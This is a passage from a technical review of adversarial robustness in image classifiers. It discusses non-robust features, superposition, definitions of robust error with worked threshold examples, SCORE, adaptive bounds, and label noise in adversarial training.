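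The low ratios also have a less damaging explanation. A picture in the non-robust dataset mostly shows the unrelated picture it started from, with a faint pattern on top. A method that learns without labels is likely to represent the visible object and miss the pattern. Supervised training encourages a network to use the pattern because the pattern helps predict the label.

Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, such as supervised and contrastive learning, even when the architecture stayed the same. The contrastive network can classify ordinary pictures well without relying on the same fragile patterns as the supervised one. These patterns therefore help to predict the class but are not necessary for recognising it.

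### Interference between features

Researchers still disagree about what perturbations are, as *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) noted. One alternative to the account of Ilyas and colleagues is based on how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features by giving each its own direction at right angles to the rest. It can represent many more if the directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it works as long as few features are active at once.

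The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features, and the network filters out any "cat" signal below 0.4. An ordinary picture might activate three of those features at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the "cat" signal, and the network filters it out. An attacker can instead raise all 100 features by 0.05 each. Each change has little effect, but together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the signal, so the network detects a cat.

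Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. When features are rarely active, such a network learns to store more of them. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from having every feature active to having about one in ten active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dropped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared, interference between features was about twice as strong without this training.

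The toy experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number of features. A network that stores more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, and the rarity of the features changes both the overlap and the number of features stored.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real network, so they trained a *sparse autoencoder* on each of several ImageNet networks with different levels of robustness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but one follows from the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust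 features, there are fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not they overlapped.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many features an attack activates. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to the greater power of repeated steps. They could not change superposition in a real network while holding everything else fixed, so they don't claim to know how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

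Interference would explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attack combines small amounts of many unrelated features. It is less clear why training on such mixtures would teach a network to recognise ordinary cats. Gorton and Lewis propose that the mixtures still encode combinations of useful features, but they did not test this with the relabelling experiment. The two accounts are compatible, because a perturbation towards "cat" may contain both faint patterns that go with cats and patterns that merely overlap with "cat" inside the network.

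### The dimensions of a concept

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation that doesn't require perturbations to contain any class information. For example, if the set of all pictures that a network calls "cat" with more than 90% confidence fills nearly the whole space of possible pictures, every dog picture will have a "cat" picture close by.

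To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence exceeds 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the *participation ratio*:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, d is 2. Adding a third direction with a tenth of the variance of either raises d only to 2.1²/2.01, or about 2.2.

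| Network | Values per picture | d for the network's class | d for natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a picture-caption similarity score of 0.6, twice what natural pictures typically reach for a short caption. The set of pictures that met this threshold had about the same dimension for a caption of random letters as for a real one, so the high dimension has little to do with what the caption means.

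Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set of cat pictures with photographs of cats, which are a small part of the set that people would call cats. People can still see a cat after someone adds faint noise in any of the 3,072 directions, so the full human set also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. A fairer test would start from noise and alter it until people confidently saw a cat. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo steered people's answers from noise with changes of ℓ2 size 30, which would leave much of the noise in place. By that test, the human set might also have far more than 20 dimensions, though probably fewer than the network's.

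Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with vulnerability by calculating the expected squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. It is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, this squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. But a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, much larger than the perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues to 0% accuracy. The ellipsoids therefore explain why another class should be fairly near, but not why such small perturbations are enough to reach it.

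Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy. Their account predicts this correlation, but it would also appear if adversarial training lowered the dimension as a side effect. Even the most robust networks had classes of far higher dimension than natural pictures.

High dimension alone also can't explain why a network trained on perturbed, wrongly labelled pictures recognises ordinary ones. A network might be easy to fool because the region it labels "cat" lies close to other pictures, even if the perturbations contain nothing that helps another network recognise cats.

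### Why perturbations made with robust networks resemble objects

Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people than those of standard networks. An attack follows the gradient, so its perturbations against a robust network tend to look meaningful too, and the animal features in these perturbations reflect this. Their paper also proves that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple model.

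Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two classes that follow bell curves. Take two measurements of a picture:

| | Average for dogs | Average for cats | Standard deviation | Weight in standard classifier | Weight in robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout length | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Faint texture | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.73 |

The snout and texture measurements separate the classes equally well, because the ratio of average to standard deviation is the same for both. The best standard classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the snout and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the texture. An attacker following the gradient therefore changes the texture ten times as much as the snout. The direction of this change is 79 degrees away from the line that joins the average cat to the average dog.

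In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier treat both measurements as noisier than they are, and the effect is larger for the measurement with the smaller variance. For a moderate bound (λ = 10 in Ilyas and colleagues' formula), the assumed variances rise from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.14, which gives the weights in the last column. The gradient is now 35 degrees from the line between the averages, so following it makes a cat's snout visibly more like a dog's. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the largest possible angle is smaller for the robust classifier, but they don't prove that the angle shrinks for every pair of classes.

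Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on bell curves. They distinguish changes that keep a picture realistic from changes that make it unrealistic, such as adding speckle. The gradient's component in any direction is the rate at which the network's output changes in that direction, so if a network responds much less to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones, its gradient must consist mostly of realistic changes. They show that an ideal classifier has this property, and found it in networks trained for robustness in several ways, including adversarial training.

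A perturbation can look like an object without being more informative about the class. In the relabelling experiment, the new network learned much less from object-like perturbations made with a robust network than from noise-like ones of the same size. A robust network responds little to faint patterns, so changing its prediction takes larger changes to the features that people also use.

### Does "predictive" mean "semantic"?

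Some researchers use "semantic" in a weaker sense that doesn't require a perturbation to predict the class. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) call a perturbation semantically explainable if it changes the regions of a picture that matter most to the classifier. They found that limiting perturbations by structural similarity instead of a norm concentrated the changes in those regions. But a perturbation can change an important region, such as a dog's face, without containing any feature that predicts the class "cat".

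Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. This is a fair description of ordinary training, which rewards any pattern that reduces the loss, but it doesn't make every such pattern part of the meaning of the class. The fine texture of a cat's fur and a stripe left by a particular camera could be equally faint and equally predictive, but only the texture is there because the animal is a cat.

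The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), accepts that the features help to predict the labels of natural pictures even though people can't recognise them. He asks whether they belong to the objects or are artefacts, patterns produced by the way a system processes its input. Artefacts may still be useful. For example, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance passes, although the siren itself hasn't changed, and a listener who understands the effect can use it to judge the ambulance's speed. A listener who thought the siren itself had changed would be wrong, even if they predicted the drop correctly.

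A feature that belongs to the class should still predict it in pictures from another source. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10. The network trained with random labels scored 55%, down from 63.3%, and the one trained with labels shifted by one class scored 44%, about the same as before. So the patterns predict the class beyond a single test set. But the new pictures are similar enough to the old ones that the patterns could still reflect a quirk of how people collect and shrink photographs.

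Being predictive in this dataset is therefore not enough to make a pattern semantic. Non-robust features probably include both kinds of pattern, and the relabelling experiment doesn't separate them, because a network can succeed in it by learning either a stripe or a fur texture. Adversarial training doesn't separate them either, because it discourages a network from using any pattern that a perturbation within the bound can reverse, whether the pattern comes from the cat or from the camera.

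## Two definitions of robustness and the function each one rewards

Adversarial training rewards constant-in-the-ball robustness, which requires a model to give the same label throughout the norm ball around an input. It could instead reward exact-in-the-ball robustness, which requires the true label for each input in the ball. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the two definitions and shows that the choice between them can determine whether the target function itself counts as a good model.

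Let h be the model, c the target function and B<sub>ε</sub>(x) the norm ball around an input x from the data. The robust error under each definition is

$$R^{\text{const}}_\varepsilon(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_\varepsilon(x):\; h(z) \neq c(x)\big]$$

$$R^{\text{exact}}_\varepsilon(h) = \Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_\varepsilon(x):\; h(z) \neq c(z)\big]$$

The two definitions differ only in which class they compare with the model's answer on the perturbed input z. The constant definition uses c(x), the class of the original input, while the exact definition uses c(z), the class of z. If the class is constant within every ball, c(z) always equals c(x), and the two errors are the same for every model.

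Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this condition "truth proximity". They recommend the exact definition as the default because the condition can fail. They also describe a third definition, used by Szegedy and colleagues, which compares the model's answer on z with its answer on x and ignores the true class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets this kind of consistency aside because a model that always gives the same answer achieves it perfectly. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that researchers have not settled on one definition.

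### A class boundary on a line

Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B at 0.5 and above. The data have a density of 1.2 on the A side and 0.8 on the B side, so 60% of inputs belong to A. An attacker can move an input by up to 0.1. One model has learned the true threshold of 0.5, and another has learned a threshold of 0.6.

Under the constant definition, the true threshold fails on every input within 0.1 of it, because the attacker can push that input across. Its robust error is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20. A threshold of 0.6 fails only on B inputs between 0.5 and 0.7. It mislabels those below 0.6 even without an attack, and the attacker can push the rest across. The robust error is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

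Under the exact definition, the true threshold never fails. The other model gives the wrong answer everywhere between 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker can reach that stretch from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. That model's error is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28.

| | Threshold at 0.5 (true) | Threshold at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 0.08 |
| Robust error, constant definition | 0.20 | 0.16 |
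| Robust error, exact definition | 0 | 0.28 |

So under the constant definition, a model that mislabels 8% of clean inputs scores better than one that mislabels none. More data or a larger network would not change this, because 0.16 is the lowest constant error any classifier can achieve here. The B inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 make up 0.16 of the data, and there are enough A inputs to pair each of them with a different A input 0.2 below it. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to the point halfway between them, so the model must fail on at least one.

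Even when the class densities are nearly equal, at 1.01 and 0.99, the best threshold under the constant definition is still 0.6. When they are exactly equal, every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same robust error, so under this definition the true boundary is no better than one that is wrong by the full size of the bound.

The exact error of 0.28 includes two kinds of mistake. For 0.12 of the data, a perturbation turns an A into a B and the model still answers A, which is an invariance error. The other 0.16 consists of B inputs that the model calls A, either as they are or after a perturbation that leaves them B. According to Diochnos and colleagues, Suggala and colleagues count a perturbation only if the model's answer on the perturbed input differs from the true class of both the original and the perturbed input, and then subtract the clean error. Their definition gives the true threshold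 an error of 0 and the other model 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so it favours the right function, but it doesn't count invariance errors.

### A gap between the classes

If we remove all the data between 0.4 and 0.6 and rescale the rest, so that the densities are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, no ball reaches across 0.5 any more. The conflict then disappears, because under both definitions the true threshold has a robust error of 0, while the threshold at 0.6 has an error of 0.10, from B inputs that the attacker can push below 0.6.

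It disappears only because the class changes in the middle of the gap. Suppose the data stay the same but the class really changes at 0.45:

| | Threshold at 0.45 (true) | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 0 |
| Robust error, constant definition | 0.075 | 0 |
| Robust error, exact definition | 0 | 0.075 |

The attacker can turn A inputs between 0.35 and 0.4 into real Bs, and the constant definition penalises the true threshold for classifying them as B. The "1" that becomes a faint "7" is a similar case. Neither model makes mistakes on clean data, so clean accuracy wouldn't show which one had learned the right function.

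The constant definition can therefore move the boundary through data that lie close to it, lowering clean accuracy. Where there is a gap in the data, it can instead put the boundary in the wrong part of the gap without lowering clean accuracy.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove a general version of the first point. The lowest possible constant error equals the lowest possible clean error exactly when some classifier with the lowest clean error has no data within the bound of its boundary. They also show that if a share q of the data is within the bound of the boundary, the best model under the constant definition has a clean error at most q above the minimum. In the first example, q is 0.20 and the actual increase is 0.08.

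If the target function has no clean errors, its constant error is q, so the best model's constant error is at most q. A model's clean error can't exceed its constant error, so the best model's clean error is also at most q. If people's judgements are right that about 3% of CIFAR-10 pictures can change class within the usual bound, an ideal robust model would lose at most about 3 points of clean accuracy because of the constant definition. Bunzel measured an average gap of 7.9 points. The 3% is uncertain and could be too low, and a real network trained on limited data may suffer more from false labels than an ideal one would. Still, the comparison suggests that the constant definition doesn't explain the whole gap. If the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues' measurements indicate, the constant definition need not reduce clean accuracy at all.

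### How far the definitions can diverge

In the earlier example of black and white pictures, the class is whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that for functions of this kind, the target itself has a constant error of 1, the worst possible score, because flipping one pixel always changes the class. A model that answers "odd" to every picture scores 0.5, so the constant definition ranks a model that has learned nothing above a perfect one.

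Diochnos and colleagues studied a less contrived case. Each input is a string of random bits, and its true class is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires seven specific bits to be 1, but the model has learned to require those seven and 53 others. A random string satisfies the true rule with probability 1/128, so the model answers "no" almost always and still has a clean error of only 0.8%.

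The model is very robust under the definition based only on changes in its answer. An attacker has to flip about 30 bits on average to change that answer, because half of the model's 60 required bits are usually 0. The constant definition gives nearly the same figure. Under the exact definition, the average distance is only about 3.5 flips, because the attacker can make the model wrong by setting the seven relevant bits to 1. The correct answer is then "yes", while the model still answers "no".

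Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces overlong rules like this for many targets. It starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a "yes" example violates it. With few such examples, many unnecessary requirements remain.

### When the original label is the right one

Diochnos and colleagues describe the constant definition as suited to cases where the aim is to recover the class of the original input from a corrupted version. Suppose the number between 0 and 1 is a medical test result, and someone falsifies it by up to 0.1. The patient's condition stays the same, so the right answer depends on the original reading. If every reading may have been falsified, 0.6 is the better threshold.

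Recent theory still makes this choice in some settings. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) studies predicting a number instead of a class, and measures error by comparing the prediction on the perturbed input with the original input's outcome. It justifies this by arguing that in practice neither the attacker nor the defender has access to the future outcome. This is reasonable for forecasting, since changing a house's record doesn't change its eventual sale price.

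Picture classifiers usually have a different purpose, which is to identify what a picture shows. If an attacker alters a picture of a horse until a panel of people see a dog, the right answer is "dog". For this purpose, the exact definition is the better standard, and its difficulties are practical.

### What the exact definition costs

Evaluating the constant definition at x requires only the model and the label of x. The exact definition also requires the true class of every other input in the ball. Around a typical CIFAR-10 picture, a bound of eight brightness levels allows 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or about 10<sup>3,780</sup> pictures. People can label only a tiny sample of these, and the dataset contains practically none.

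A simple problem from Gourdeau and colleagues shows why labels on ordinary data may not be enough. Inputs are strings of bits, and either the first bit alone or the second bit alone determines the class. The two bits are always equal in the data, so a learner can choose either rule and make no errors on clean examples. But if an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. Any learner therefore has an exact error of at least one half under one of the two rules. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the two bits are equal in those too.

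Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to a general impossibility result. Call a set of possible target functions trivial if it contains at most two functions and they disagree on every input. For any other set, no algorithm can guarantee a low exact error under every data distribution if the number of random examples grows at most polynomially with the input length and the required precision. This holds even when the attacker can flip only one bit. In ordinary learning, by contrast, many useful sets of functions can be learned from examples under any distribution.

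Exact robustness may still be feasible despite this result, because real data don't come from the worst possible distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues show that the "yes if certain bits are all 1" rules can be learned when the bits are uniformly random, or nearly so, and the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. With a larger budget, the number of examples required grows faster than any polynomial.

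A learner that can ask for the label of any input it chooses can learn these rules exactly, leaving no errors for an attacker to exploit. For images, this would mean having people label perturbed images during training. Gourdeau and colleagues' argument with the two bits suggests that such labels would be most useful where several plausible functions agree on the data but disagree on nearby inputs.

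Near-perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee exact robustness either. Diochnos and colleagues considered random strings of 10,000 bits and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of them. By flipping up to about 117 bits, an attacker can turn half of all strings into ones the classifier already gets wrong. With about 234 flips, the attacker can do this to 99% of them.

The reason is that in high dimensions, the number of 1s varies little relative to the length of the string. Here it averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the classifier errs only on the 1% of strings with the most 1s, its errors begin at about 5,116, so a string with 5,000 is about 116 flips from an error. The isoperimetric inequality, a theorem in geometry, implies that no other arrangement of the same number of errors keeps them further from the remaining strings.

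Diochnos and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover distributions of images. It also doesn't apply to the target function, since a classifier with no errors has no misclassified inputs for an attacker to find. Under the constant definition, by contrast, even the target function can fail. But the result means that high exact robust accuracy may require an almost perfect model, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied exact robustness much less than constant robustness.

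### Following the label distribution

One proposed repair changes what adversarial training asks for inside the ball. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, treat the truth about an input as a distribution over labels, p(y|x). Ordinary adversarial training asks the model to be as confident about a cat behind a light haze as about the clear picture. Their alternative, the *self-consistent robust error* (SCORE), asks for confidence that falls with the true probability of "cat":

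$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution p<sub>θ</sub> is from the true one, and is zero only if they match. The usual objective uses p(y|x) where SCORE uses p(y|x′). As a result, the true distribution generally doesn't minimize the usual objective, which Pang and colleagues regard as a paradox. Under SCORE, the true distribution has zero error. They tested both objectives by training a small network on 60,000 examples with a single numerical input and a known label distribution. The network came close to the true distribution when trained with SCORE, but not when trained with the usual objective.

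On real data nobody knows how the label distribution changes inside the ball. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate it, but the estimates were too noisy to train with. They therefore replaced KL with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives a bound on the error they want to reduce:

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

C is the average, over the data, of the largest change in the true label distribution within the ball. It doesn't depend on the model, so lowering the usual error lowers the upper limit on SCORE. In effect, training again uses the label of the original picture.

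The threshold example shows what this substitution loses. Let D be 0 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ. The true class changes within the ball for 20% of the data, so C is 0.20.

| | Usual error | Upper limit on SCORE | SCORE itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 (true) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

SCORE favours the true threshold by a wide margin, but its upper limit favours the wrong one. The lower limit offers some protection because it implies that SCORE can be zero only if the usual error equals C, so training should stop before the usual error falls below that value. Pang and colleagues suggest this partly explains why adversarial training often gets worse if it continues too long. But C is unknown for real datasets, and reaching it doesn't guarantee the right function, since a threshold at 0.65 also has a usual error of exactly 0.20.

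Pang and colleagues did not design SCORE for perturbations that change the class. For evaluation, they assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball and only its probability varies. Under that assumption, the constant and exact definitions give the same accuracy, and SCORE corrects the constant definition's requirement of too much confidence. The formula would handle a class change correctly given the right distributions, but the training method doesn't supply them.

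Their practical change, replacing KL with squared error, did improve results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on original and perturbed images. In a small network trained with TRADES, the change raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. With Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by one percentage point and clean accuracy fell slightly.

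A larger network trained with a million extra generated pictures reached 88.61% clean accuracy, compared with 85.97% for an earlier model of the same design, and robust accuracy was about the same. Much of that gain depended on how heavily TRADES weights its penalty. When Pang and colleagues lowered the weight from 6 to 3, their network's clean accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60%. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore recoverable, but these improvements aren't evidence that the model had learned how labels change inside the ball. Pang and colleagues say that a trade-off remains when training data are limited.

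### Adapting the bound

Another repair keeps the original label but changes the size of the ball. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the data should determine whether a model may change its answer under a small perturbation. In the 2021 paper, they use four points in a plane to show the problem with a single bound. Two points of opposite classes on the left are 0.2 apart, and another such pair on the right is 1.1 apart. The bound can't exceed 0.1 without creating a conflict on the left, but a bound of 0.1 lets the decision boundary pass needlessly close to one of the points on the right.

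Their *adaptive robust loss* sets no fixed bound on the size of a perturbation. It takes the largest ball around each input in which the most accurate classifier gives a constant answer, and requires the model to be constant there too. The true threshold in the first example is then no longer penalized. Its loss is 0 because the ball around an input at 0.45 has radius 0.05 and stops at the class boundary.

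Taken literally, though, the loss is strict. A model with its threshold at 0.501 would fail on every B input, even one at 0.9, because its constant region ends 0.001 too soon. Its loss would be 0.40, the same as for a threshold at 0.6.

The less strict version they propose for actual datasets gives each training input a ball whose radius is a fraction of the distance to the nearest training input with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap. With plenty of data from the first example and a fraction of one half, the true threshold has a loss of 0, the threshold at 0.501 has a loss of 0.0016, and the threshold at 0.6 has a loss of 0.16. So the adapted bound corrects the preference for the wrong function when data lie on both sides of the boundary.

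To train with it, they sample random points from each ball and give them the original label. They prove that a classifier which copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, if each input has only one possible label. They conjecture that the same holds for other learning methods. Their tests with neural networks used small artificial datasets, so they don't show how well the method works on photographs.

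The repair is weakest in the gaps between classes. Chowdhury and Urner have to define what the most accurate classifier does where there are no data, and they assign each empty point to the nearer class. In the example with the gap, this puts the boundary at 0.5 even if the class really changes at 0.45. An A input at 0.4 then gets a ball of radius 0.1, which includes points between 0.45 and 0.5 that are really B.

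Real datasets have wide gaps of this kind. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so with a fraction of one half every digit would get a radius of at least 0.37. That is larger than the usual bound of 0.3, at which people already read many altered digits as different ones. On CIFAR-10 the radius would be at least 0.106, or 27 brightness levels instead of the usual eight. Random sampling in such a ball would rarely find a picture whose class has changed, but the adaptive loss covers the whole ball, including class-changing pictures that a person could make with an image editor. A smaller fraction would exclude more of these pictures, but the distances between training pictures don't show how small it should be.

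## How adversarial training impairs learning when the class changes

Neither repair removes every wrong copied label, and those that remain can harm training in two ways. The network may memorise them one picture at a time, which makes its answers on new pictures less reliable. Researchers treat this as a case of *label noise*. The network may instead learn a general rule that ignores the differences people use to tell two classes apart. Tramèr and colleagues call this *excessive invariance*.

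### Copied labels as label noise

In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat a picture's true label as a probability distribution over possible labels. Suppose everyone calls 100 nearly identical pictures cats, and a perturbation then makes each one look slightly like a dog, so that people answer "cat" only 90% of the time. Collecting one new answer per picture would give about 90 "cat" labels and ten "dog" labels, but adversarial training labels all 100 "cat". Dong and colleagues count at least 10% of these labels as noisy, even though "cat" is still the best single answer for every picture.

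Their count therefore includes overconfident labels as well as false ones. They prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of noisy labels is at least the average *total variation distance* between the true and the copied label distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

They then derive a minimum amount of noise for an attacker who knows the true label probabilities and takes one step in the direction that lowers the probability of the original label:

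$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)\,c_{\min}}{2L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2\,c_{\max}}{4} \;-\; s$$

Here p<sub>e</sub> is the share of noisy labels among the perturbed pictures, and q is the average true probability of the labels on the original pictures. L limits how steeply the probability of the original label can change, and c<sub>min</sub> and c<sub>max</sub> are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability. The last term, s, allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of pictures grows. For small bounds, the guaranteed share of noisy labels grows with ε and shrinks as the original labels become more certain.

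The formula shows what the noise depends on, but it probably guarantees nothing for real photographs. It uses the smallest curvature over all directions in which a picture can change, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them. Some changes, such as repainting part of the wall behind a cat, don't affect the probability of "cat" at all. If the curvature is zero in even one direction, the first term vanishes and the guaranteed minimum is below zero.

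A real attacker doesn't know the true probabilities, so Dong and colleagues extend the proof to attacks on a trained network. They show that the network's predictions approximate the true probabilities if many training pictures lie close together. With ten classes, their formula requires clusters of about 150 training pictures on average to give 95% confidence that the sampling error is below one half for at least half of the pictures. CIFAR-10 photographs are too varied to form such clusters at distances near 8/255, and wider clusters increase another error term. The case for label noise on photographs therefore depends on experiments.

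### The late fall in robust accuracy

The main experimental evidence concerns *robust overfitting*, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. If adversarial training goes on long enough, robust accuracy on test pictures starts to fall. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.35% to 41.42% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%.

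Wrong labels are known to produce this kind of curve. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), networks trained on partly random labels reached their best test accuracy before they had fitted the noisy labels. They learned simple patterns first and memorised the errors later. Robust accuracy also fell late in training without any added random labels. Dong and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the perturbations had already made some of the copied labels wrong.

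To separate the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training, researchers perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using a robust network and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without updating the perturbations. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Networks trained on the unperturbed pictures, or on pictures with Gaussian noise of up to 80/255, didn't. So the overfitting depends on what the perturbations contain, not just their size.

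But this doesn't show that people would have given the perturbed pictures different labels. Ilyas and colleagues found in their relabelling experiment that perturbations can contain faint patterns of another class, and that networks learn from them. If a perturbed picture keeps its original label, "cat", but contains a faint dog pattern, a network trained on it learns a misleading association, even if every viewer still sees a cat.

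Two further results fit the formula. Dong and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by lowering the perturbation bound and, separately, by training only on the pictures whose labels an ensemble of networks rated most probable. But smaller bounds and clearer pictures also make the training task easier, so other explanations would also predict these results.

They also trained networks for much longer than usual. In a large network, robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 passes through the data. In a medium-sized network it rose and stayed high, and in a small one it only fell. Ordinary training shows a similar second fall, but often only when many labels are wrong. This resemblance suggests that some labels in adversarial training may also be wrong, but it doesn't show which ones or why.

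### Softening the labels

If copied labels are too confident, replacing them with better ones should help. Dong and colleagues first train a robust network in the usual way. They then train a second network on labels that mix the original label with the first network's predictions for each perturbed picture. Before mixing, they adjust the predictions with a *temperature*, which makes the probabilities more even when it is above 1.

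Suppose that, after the temperature adjustment, the first network gives a perturbed horse a 70% probability of being a horse and 30% of being a dog. With a weight of 0.8 on this prediction and 0.2 on the original label, the new label is 76% horse and 24% dog. Dong and colleagues choose the temperature and weight automatically on separate validation pictures. The results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, were:

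| Labels for perturbed pictures | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% |
| Softened, with fixed settings from earlier work | 48.76% | 46.33% | 82.89% |
| Softened, with automatic settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% |

The automatic settings cut the late fall from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25, and from 5.04 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100. But training with the original labels and stopping at the best moment would also avoid the late fall. Compared with that, the softened labels added 1.7 points of robust accuracy and 1.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

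The gain is good evidence that the original labels are too confident for training, but weaker evidence that the class had changed, because softened labels can also help on unperturbed pictures. Peterson and colleagues' networks gained one percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures when trained on human label distributions. The first network had also learned from labels copied from the original pictures, so where a horse had become a dog, it may have learned to label the result a horse. A network trained on its predictions could then learn the same error.

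Nobody checked the softened labels against human answers. Dong and colleagues note that the true label distribution of a perturbed photograph is usually unknown, so they ran one test on blends of two CIFAR-10 pictures. The proportions of each blend gave its true distribution. The best settings for individual blends fell within a fairly narrow range, which supports using the same settings for every picture. The test doesn't show that the method recovers what people see in adversarial perturbations.

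A direct test would have people label the perturbed training pictures, then compare a network trained with their labels to one trained with equally soft labels that don't depend on what each perturbation changed. If only the human labels helped, the likely cause of the impairment would be that perturbations change what the pictures show.

There is little direct evidence that photograph classifiers are trained on false labels, beyond the one ambiguous horse that Bartoldson and colleagues found. They suggested removing such pictures during training but didn't test this. They did remove the 727 invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raised their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Accuracy had to rise because the model had misclassified every picture they removed, and the increase doesn't show how a network would learn without such pictures.

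### Models that miss a change of class

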